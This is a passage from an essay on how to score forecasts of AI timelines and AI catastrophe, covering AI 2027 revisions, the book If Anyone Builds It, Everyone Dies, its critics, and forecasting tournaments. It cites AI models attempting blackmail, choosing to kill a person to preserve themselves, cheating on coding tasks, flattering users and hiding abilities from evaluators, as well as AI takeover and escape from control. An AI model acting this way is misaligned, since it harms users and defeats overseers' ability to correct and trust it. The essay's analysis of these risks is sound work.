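| December 2025 | The team's model of when AI fully automates coding | 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model |
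| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding | From late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Timelines in general | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Medians for AI that can replace human AI researchers | From about the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2030 (Lifland) to 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the December 2025 delay in forecast dates largely to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る* (2026) gives the new model's representative dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence.

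Newspapers reported this change as a delayed catastrophe. The Guardian's headline said that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The new forecast gave no date for that destruction, as HotNews.ro notes in its summary of the Guardian's article. In January 2026, Eli Lifland objected to articles that implied the authors had been confident about 2027, and wrote that they "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year".

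The next two revisions brought the dates forward again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding by more than a year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report only a small change in August, when they began to use two new kinds of evidence, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. But according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo's modal year went from 2027 to 2028, and his probability of AI that outperforms top experts by the end of 2027 fell from 25 to 23 percent.

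All of these revisions came before the end of 2027, so they are ordinary updates, not excuses for a missed date. They also moved the date both earlier and later, unlike a doomsday preacher's repeated postponements. But if the intelligence explosion comes in any year from 2027 to the early 2030s, frequent revision will let the authors point to some version of their forecast that was close. Time-averaged scoring prevents this by counting each version only for the time it was in force.

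A critic also has to compare estimates of the same milestone. The 2028 estimate is for the intelligence explosion, the 2034 estimate is for superintelligence, and the 2027 estimate is for automated AI research, so the differences between them don't show that a forecast has swung wildly.

The milestones are hard to verify. The authors count coding as fully automated once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Probably no company will ever face that choice, so even someone who knew everything that had happened might have to guess what its managers would have preferred. The authors could solve this by naming a judge in advance, as Metaculus does for its most important questions.

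### Sixty-five percent of the predicted pace

The scenario also included predictions for 2025, whose deadlines have passed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted, and the project later put the figure at "more like 75%".

The 65 percent figure measures the pace of progress, not the share of predictions that came true. After 12 months, AI had progressed about as far as the authors had expected it to in eight. If that pace had continued, the capabilities expected by the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, would have taken 51 months and arrived in mid-2029. At 75 percent of the expected pace, they would have taken 44 months and arrived around the end of 2028.

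The overall figure depends on which measures the authors averaged and how they handled their mistakes. Early in 2025 they overestimated how much AI was helping programmers, because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had not yet published a study showing that AI could slow them down. The AI Futures Project explains that their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. Recorded progress was therefore close to zero, though the help programmers got from AI may have grown considerably. In a discussion hosted by Second Thoughts, one author says that an especially low component of the grade mostly reflected this change of mind, and that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

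The authors deserve credit for publishing a grade that showed their scenario was too fast. But they chose the grading method themselves, and an independent grader might have reached a different figure with the same data. The first year's results show most clearly that events moved in the direction the scenario described, but more slowly overall. They did not test whether superintelligence would kill anyone.

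### The revision of November 2026

The latest revision reversed the conclusion that the scenario was too fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that progress due to AI's own contribution was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed development. They defined this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

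Lifland and his co-authors relied mainly on a METR report on Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing employees. METR estimated that since October 2025, scores on an internal index of test results had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed in October 2026. Since 80 percent of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and his co-authors use.

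That figure is uncertain. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates under other assumptions about test difficulty range from 1.1 to 2.9. If the speed-up was 1.1, AI would have made progress only 1.08 times as fast, and the claim to be ahead of the scenario would have little support. METR also removed from the public version its evidence that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change.

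If METR is right, the team's earlier model greatly underestimated the speed of progress, whereas critics usually allege the opposite error. In August, even the version with Kokotajlo's assumptions gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. A scorer who had set her limit at 5 percent would therefore have to reject the model.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI remains much weaker at real work than such forecasts imply. He measures the length of a task by how long it would take a person. The length of real tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario projected. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because he says it has not published enough detail, while METR's estimate is about Anthropic alone, so both could be right about the companies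 they studied. They also measure different things, since most tests in METR's index have clear goals and checkable answers, and real research often has neither.

Mowshowitz accepts that progress has accelerated but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. If none arrives by the end of that year, a forecaster who gave 65 percent would have a Brier score of 0.42, and one who gave 35 percent would have 0.12. If one does arrive, the scores would be reversed.

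The condition could void the forecast. Lifland and his co-authors want the industry to pause or substantially slow frontier development, and if they succeed, their date can't be tested. They haven't said how large a slowdown counts as substantial. A scorer should ask them before the end of 2027, since afterwards both they and their critics could choose a threshold that suits their view of whether the forecast failed.

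Some reactions to the METR report went beyond AI capabilities. Lifland wrote that he feared humanity "might no longer be in control of our future" in 3 to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Both periods end in November 2027, but "might" and "potential" don't specify a probability. One reader asked whether losing control meant that AI would prevent people from shutting it down. An OpenAI employee replied that some people used the phrase as a euphemism for extinction and others for a gradual loss of power. Neither warning can be scored unless its author adds a probability and a definition.

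### Have AI doomsdays already passed?

In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI-safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. To support this accusation, a critic needs an example of an advocate predicting a catastrophe by a date that has passed.

The AI-risk documents that critics usually cite give no date for a catastrophe. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but it didn't say that disaster would follow if companies refused. Later that year the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Time*, Yudkowsky demanded a shutdown of advanced AI development and expected everyone to die otherwise, but he set no deadline.

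Critics also cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI was worried about misuse such as disinformation and had not predicted the end of the world, so the case is not a failed doomsday forecast.

Some advocates have called for regulating AI models trained with amounts of computing power that now look low. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, suggested that models trained with between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations could pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, which is a good reason to think that The Future Society set the limit too low. But regulating a model doesn't imply that it will cause a disaster.

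The strongest examples of missed dates are about capabilities. Participants in *Musk on AGI Timeframes* recall a 2002 interview in which Yudkowsky gave 2005 to 2020 as a conservative range for the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would transform the world. If they remember it correctly, that forecast failed at the end of 2020 and belongs in his record, though it didn't predict that everyone would be dead by then. A scorer should find the interview before entering the claim.

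When one supporter of AI safety publicly asked for examples of specific AI catastrophes that had been predicted for a date now past, nobody supplied one that qualified. This is only modest evidence that no such predictions exist, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them shared the supporter's views. Musk's 2014 comment is probably the best example critics could have offered, since its time limit had expired only weeks earlier. But it is a single vague remark by someone outside the research field, and it doesn't show that advocates in general have been predicting catastrophe by specific dates.

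The same supporter accepted that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged by about the start of 2035, ten years after that statement. This deadline is also for a capability, but critics can check it, and the supporter set it before knowing the outcome.

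## AI-risk claims without a date

A warning about AI that gives no date can't expire as Musk's did. The two best-known examples are the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book makes a very confident forecast about what happens if someone builds a certain kind of machine, but the statement makes no forecast, so the two need different verdicts.

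### The statement of 2023

Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order.

The signatories didn't say that the disaster they named would happen, and they gave no deadline, probability or condition. The word "should" makes their sentence a recommendation, so years without a disaster can't make it false. Someone could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely, because even a 0.1 percent chance of eight billion deaths amounts to eight million expected deaths, more than governments reported for Covid-19.

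Critics can still argue that the risk is too small to matter even at those stakes, or that no available measure would reduce it. Those would be good reasons to reject the priority, but they wouldn't show that a forecast had failed. A scorer should leave the statement out of her tally, or mark it unscorable if someone else has already included it. Forecasts that a signatory made elsewhere, such as Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, get their own entries.

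### Why the book gives no date

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The predicted event is unambiguous. They give no percentage, but they call it "vanishingly unlikely" that such an AI would end up with preferences that match ours, so a scorer can read the claim as close to certain. The claim applies only if someone builds a superintelligence and does so with methods like today's, and it gives no date for the building or the deaths.

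They explain the omission on the book's website, under the heading *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*. They say that some predictions are "easy calls" and others are "hard calls", and that people can know a technology is coming without knowing when. Their example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions and wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. He could not have added that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years, although that would have been very useful to know. They also point to forecasters who did give dates for AI. In 2021 the Metaculus community expected the first truly general AI in 2049. A year later the forecast was 2037, and a year after that it was 2033.

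Szilard's letter is a good argument for leaving out a date when nobody knows it, but not for being nearly certain. The letter, which Albert Einstein signed, called very powerful bombs conceivable but much less certain than the chain reaction itself. An undated warning can also rest on steps that people can check early, as Szilard's did. Earlier in 1939, he and Walter Zinn had found in the laboratory that uranium releases extra neutrons when it splits, which a chain reaction requires. If they had found none, his warning would have lost most of its force six years before anyone could test a bomb.

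The text urges humanity to react soon, but that doesn't set a deadline either, because it also says smarter-than-human AI might take another ten years or arrive tomorrow. Its proposed remedy, an international agreement to stop anyone from building such AI, would still make sense if the AI were a century away.

### What would count as superintelligence?

Until somebody builds a superintelligence, years without a catastrophe barely test the claim, as with the doctor's warning about a dose that nobody has taken. Yudkowsky and Soares say that weaker AI can't kill everyone.

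If the machine were built and humanity survived, that would be strong evidence against the forecast. Suppose the forecast gives extinction a 95 percent chance and a critic gives it 5 percent. Survival would then favour the critic's view by 19 to 1 (0.95 against 0.05), and a reader who started at even odds would end up only 5 percent confident in the forecast.

That test needs an agreed trigger. Otherwise, whenever a new system proves harmless, a defender can reply that it wasn't superintelligent yet, and the claim will never fail. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time "before", when AI is too weak to kill us all, and a time "after", when an AI that tried would succeed. An AI could have that power and never use it, so the definition isn't circular. But nobody can observe the power safely, so in practice only a catastrophe would prove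 that "after" had begun.

A count of computing operations would be easier to check. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that anybody who predicted danger at a specific number of operations really could be proved wrong. The trouble is that programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a number chosen today may describe a much stronger machine in ten years. Performance is a better basis for the definition, which might read:

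> An AI system counts as superintelligent once it meets two conditions. A panel that both sides chose in advance must find that it outperforms the best human specialists at at least 95 of 100 listed kinds of mental work, including scientific research, computer hacking, persuasion and military planning. It must also have spent a year running long projects with internet access. The claim fails if humans are still alive ten years after the system meets both conditions.

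The list prevents either side from choosing the tasks afterwards. The year of work with internet access rules out a machine that never left a locked laboratory. The ten years are needed because the claim doesn't specify how soon the deaths would follow, and an AI might need time to build factories that run without people. The claim's authors can name a longer period now if they think ten years is too short.

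| What happens | Verdict on the book's claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody has built such a system by 2060 | Open, because somebody still could |
| A system qualifies in 2032 and kills everyone in 2035 | Fulfilled, with nobody left to record it |
| A system qualifies in 2032 and humanity is alive at the end of 2042 | Failed |
| A system qualifies in 2032 and kills 90 percent of humanity by 2042 | Failed as worded, though the authors' theory would gain credibility |
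| A system built by methods unlike today's qualifies, and humanity survives | Open, because that system doesn't test the claim |

Yudkowsky and Soares could object that a system might pass this test and still be too weak to defeat humanity. If they put the chance that it is strong enough at 70 percent, and the chance that a strong enough system kills everyone at 95 percent, the probability of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.34. Survival would then favour the critic by less than 3 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. They should therefore state the chance that the system is strong enough before anyone builds it, since a low figure given afterwards would rescue almost any theory.

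The definition also makes it harder to count the claim as failed, because an AI that hid its abilities from the panel would never qualify. The claim would then stay open however long humanity lived alongside that AI.

### The charge that nothing can test the theory

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, and their essay begins by noting that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implies about existing AI systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a dangerous superintelligence as proof. The book is about the results of training, and companies have already trained many AIs. The founders argue that a theory of training is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence.

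Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory most naturally predicts that people would sometimes catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and they rarely or never see this. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office could likewise be generous or planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence.

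The comparison with the colleague is weaker than it looks, because people trust him after meeting thousands of colleagues, almost none of them poisoners, and nobody has yet met a machine that could overpower humanity. S.K., a forum user who answered the essay point by point, adds that no known AI could take over or survive without people, so one with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying. Friendly conversations are therefore about equally likely whether or not the book is right. They neither refute nor support the book, and its case needs other evidence.

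How early undated AI-risk claims can be tested depends largely on whether AI will cross from "before" to "after" in one step. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people can test their safety methods only before the crossing, and that the methods must then work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stretch. They compare a future AI with Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They think AIs in that stretch would resist control only in some circumstances, so people would see problems and correct them. S.K. objects that the developers in *AI 2027* also improve their systems step by step, yet don't notice that one of the middle versions has gone wrong. A scenario can show that this might happen, but it isn't evidence that it will. If the middle stretch does exist, both theories can be tested in it, long before the final trigger.

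Barnett had made a similar complaint in 2024, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published its plan for communicating with the public. He wrote that several people there seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80 percent unless the world paused AI development, while his own figure was below 20 percent. He argued that anyone with a model good enough to justify such confidence should be able to make new predictions about the years before the disaster, and that MIRI rarely made any. Two of the main replies to this criticism came from the discussion that followed.

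### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky's reply, according to Barnett, is that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out because forecasting usually gets harder with distance, but other participants gave examples in which endpoints clearly are easier to predict. No physicist can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a billion billion (0.5 to the 60th power). Similarly, a chess player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, but can be sure that it will beat him.

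The other side also gave examples in which a person who understood the endpoint would know something about the path, even if she couldn't predict every detail. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month. Climate scientists who forecast the year 2100 also forecast 2040 and 2070.

Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore leave the path vague, but their examples don't help establish the endpoint. We can predict the endpoint in those examples because physicists have watched many atoms decay and Stockfish has beaten people in many games. The chess comparison also assumes most of what the book has to prove, including that the AI wants to win, that its gain is humanity's loss and that all humans face a single AI. Barnett raised all of these doubts. Yudkowsky writes in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* that one should ask which futures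 are possible and which are ruled out, and that seemingly forced conclusions about the future should be relatively rare. By that standard, a forced conclusion that everyone will die needs an unusually good argument.

### Do the rival theories predict anything different?

Kokotajlo, who later discussed the matter with Barnett in person, defended MIRI differently. He said that nobody can call a theory unfalsifiable on its own, because evidence always tests it against a rival. MIRI expects disaster and its critics don't, but both expect much the same events until it is too late, so today's evidence favours neither. Readers can still judge whether a forecaster avoids making bets and specific predictions. Kokotajlo thought that MIRI was more willing to make them than most intellectuals, but less willing than some others who worry about AI.

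He is right that a test needs a rival theory. But if both theories predict the same events, the argument gives a reader who puts MIRI's theory at 10 percent no reason to change that estimate, let alone move to near-certainty.

Another participant objected that a return tomorrow would refute "Jesus will not come again", while no finite wait would refute "Jesus will come again". Kokotajlo replied with the hazard-rate method, in which each day without a return counts slightly against the claim that Jesus will come again. Both are correct, because the participant was asking what strictly contradicts a claim, while Kokotajlo was asking what should change a reader's confidence in it.

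Barnett also disagrees with MIRI about what will happen before the end. He and his co-founders expect problems to appear gradually and developers to fix them, as they say happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If AIs became harder to correct with each version before the end, that would be evidence against their view and for the book's.

One participant noted that MIRI's researchers had grown more confident in their theory over the years, which suggests that it had some testable content. If observations had raised their confidence, the opposite observations would have lowered it. Someone else replied that a mathematician can become sure of a theorem without observing anything. MIRI's researchers could settle this by listing the observations that changed their minds, so that critics could ask what the opposite results would have been.

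### Behaviour that the authors say fits

The last main reply is that current AIs already behave as the theory implies. In material published alongside the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six examples. One model tried blackmail, several chose to kill a person in a hypothetical scenario to preserve themselves, and another regularly cheated on programming tasks. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots drove some users to delusion or suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say the list looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts.

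Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is something humans do, so the list fits human-like drives better. S.K. replies with stranger cases, such as a version of ChatGPT that kept writing about spirals and got users to post messages about them. Because there is no agreed definition of "alien", each side can count the same behaviour as evidence for its own view.

The examples are still evidence, but how much they prove depends on the rival. The figures below are invented.

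| Theory | Chance of seeing such a list by 2025 | How far the list favours "alien drives" over it |
|---|---|---|
| AIs have alien drives | 95% | |
| AIs have human-like drives, good and bad | 90% | 1.06 to 1 |
| It is easy to make AIs nice | 20% | 4.75 to 1 |

The list is good evidence against the claim that good behaviour would be easy to achieve, but it barely weakens the position of Barnett and his co-founders, who call flattery and cheating plausible risks.

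Credit for a prediction also depends on who made it first. A reader who commented on Barnett and colleagues points out that researchers had seen machines exploit their scoring rules before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for moving towards a goal but lost none for moving away, so it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Anyone who knew the field could have expected later systems to cheat, so Yudkowsky and Soares deserve no special credit for expecting it.

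Another reader defends undated claims, saying that some arguments about risk have to rest on logic because the dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable. An argument can be sound before anyone has observed what it predicts, but the premises here concern what training does to an AI, and experiments on present systems can provide evidence about them.

Both sides could settle more by writing down a prediction they disagree on. For instance, the authors might predict that a model trained to stop deceiving its testers will still deceive them in at least half of the situations that the training didn't cover. Barnett and his co-founders could predict that the share will fall below a tenth and keep falling with each new version. The result wouldn't prove that superintelligence is deadly or safe, but at least one side would have to explain a failed prediction.

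### A tournament on the end of the world

Some researchers hoped that short-range forecasts could show whose long-range forecasts to believe. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of its 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI or nuclear war, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They answered 172 questions and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers expected the two groups to pool their strengths and converge.

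Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion didn't materially change the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. The experts were more pessimistic, above all about AI. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Both forecasts have a deadline, but survival until 2100 would barely test them, because it would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1.

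Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence without bias, but less so if they were seeking support for what they already believed. People who worried most about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where results would soon have proved them wrong. They also overestimated how worried the others were. This pattern fits both motivated reasoning and a sincere belief that the danger comes late, so it can't show that the worried participants were wrong.

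By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Measure | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
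| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four results depend on how fast AI improved in general, so they aren't four independent tests, just as ten warnings of one famine aren't ten tests. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the four ratios, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The ratio for any one measure is only between 2 and 4.

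The experts' lead on AI also doesn't show that they were better forecasters overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts seem to have expected faster progress in every technology, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

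The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range estimates of risk. The tournament's results therefore didn't show whose extinction forecasts to trust, since someone who forecasts test scores well may know nothing about what a superintelligence would do.

More questions will resolve in 2030. One concerns a capability, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom judging whether AGI exists. Experts put the chance of a "yes" at 9 percent and superforecasters put it at 1 percent, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

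### Looking for a question that would change minds

The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive method, adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and talked online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Rosenberg, who worked on this project and the earlier one, examines the method's limits in *Belief updating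 in AI-risk debates* (2025).

The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved far towards the other. Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether, before 2030, independent testers would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of 20.

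The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the exercise can't show how experts in general would respond. It does suggest that even a well-chosen question about the next few years will settle little, though a theory's proponents can still lose credibility if they refuse to answer such questions.

The two groups agreed much more when the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The worried group's median was then 40 percent and the sceptics' was 30 percent. Part of their disagreement was about timing. A sceptic who thinks disaster by 2100 is very unlikely may accept a fairly high chance of serious harm eventually, so he does not necessarily reject every undated warning.

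### Scoring reassurances

"AI will stay controllable" is also an undated claim, and a scorer should ask the same questions about it as about a warning, starting with what would count as losing control. If the claim meant that no AI would ever act beyond what its owners allowed, it had failed by 2026, when AI agents accessed the systems of outside organisations without authorisation. If it meant that humanity would never permanently lose the ability to correct or shut down AI systems, it is still open.

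A speaker who chooses between these readings after an incident can dismiss each one as "not a real loss of control", just as a defender of the book can say that a harmless AI wasn't really superintelligent. Both can avoid this by saying in advance what would make their claim fail. The speaker could say, for example, that his claim fails if an AI keeps running on outside computers for 30 days after its developers have tried to stop it.

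A condition can make a reassurance impossible to disprove, just as it can with a warning. "AI will stay controllable if companies take reasonable care" can never fail if the speaker treats any loss of control as proof of carelessness. To make the claim testable, the speaker has to define reasonable care while companies can still take it.

A single escape would refute the claim "AI will never escape control". Time without an escape supports the claim only for the period that has passed, and only if that period tested it. If the claim is about superintelligence, years in which no superintelligence exists don't count in its favour, just as they don't count against Yudkowsky and Soares.

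Barnett and colleagues offer a reassurance of this kind when they say that people will be able to observe problems and correct course during the middle stretch, when AIs can resist control in some circumstances. The claim has no date, but it can be tested once such AIs arrive. It would then fail if an AI caused a catastrophe through a fault that earlier systems hadn't revealed, or one that developers had seen but couldn't fix. Barnett and colleagues' evidence that models became easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is relevant but weak, because controlling a model that can't resist its developers doesn't test whether they could correct one that can.

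Reassurances with numbers are easier to score. One reader who commented on Barnett and colleagues guessed that the chance of a single AI or person holding more power than everyone else combined within ten years was less than 0.001 percent, and offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. If it doesn't happen, his Brier score will be almost exactly zero. If it does, he will score 0.99998, while someone who said 1 percent will score 0.98. Those scores are nearly the same, although the second person gave the event a thousand times the probability. For claims this extreme, the scorer should report the likelihood ratio beside the Brier score.

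Reassurances that a technology is far away can fail quickly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that in 1903 the *New York Times* suggested a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew two months and eight days later. The superforecasters' 2.3 percent forecast for the mathematics gold medal was much more careful but wrong in the same direction, with a Brier score of 0.95. Neither miss shows that the technology is dangerous.

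### Warnings and reassurances side by side

The verdicts in this table are those for the end of 2026.

| Claim | Deadline | Trigger | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dated warnings** | | | | |
| Musk, 2014: "something seriously dangerous" | November 2024 | None | Failed on the best-supported reading | Proof that he meant a lesser event that had occurred by then |
| Hinton, 2024: 10–20% chance of extinction | December 2054 | None | Open | Extinction, or the deadline, after which it gets a Brier score |
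| **Undated warnings** | | | | |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023: extinction risk should be a priority | None | None | Unscorable, since it forecasts nothing | A signatory's own forecast, which would need a separate entry |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025: everyone dies | None | Superintelligence built with methods like today's | Open | Extinction after the trigger, or ten years of survival under the definition above |
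| **Dated reassurances and sceptical forecasts** | | | | |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of AI gold at the Olympiad | End of 2025 | None | The event happened; Brier score 0.95 | Only an error in the recorded result |
| Reader's comment: less than 0.001% chance that one AI or person dominates all others | Ten years after the comment | None | Open | Such a concentration of power, or the deadline |
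| **Undated reassurances** | | | | |
| "AI will stay controllable" | None | None stated | Failed if it covers every unauthorised act; open if it means permanent loss of control | An AI that people can't stop, or wording that fixes the meaning |
| Barnett and colleagues, 2025: people will see problems and correct them | None | AIs that can sometimes resist control | Open | A catastrophe from a fault that nobody saw or nobody could fix |
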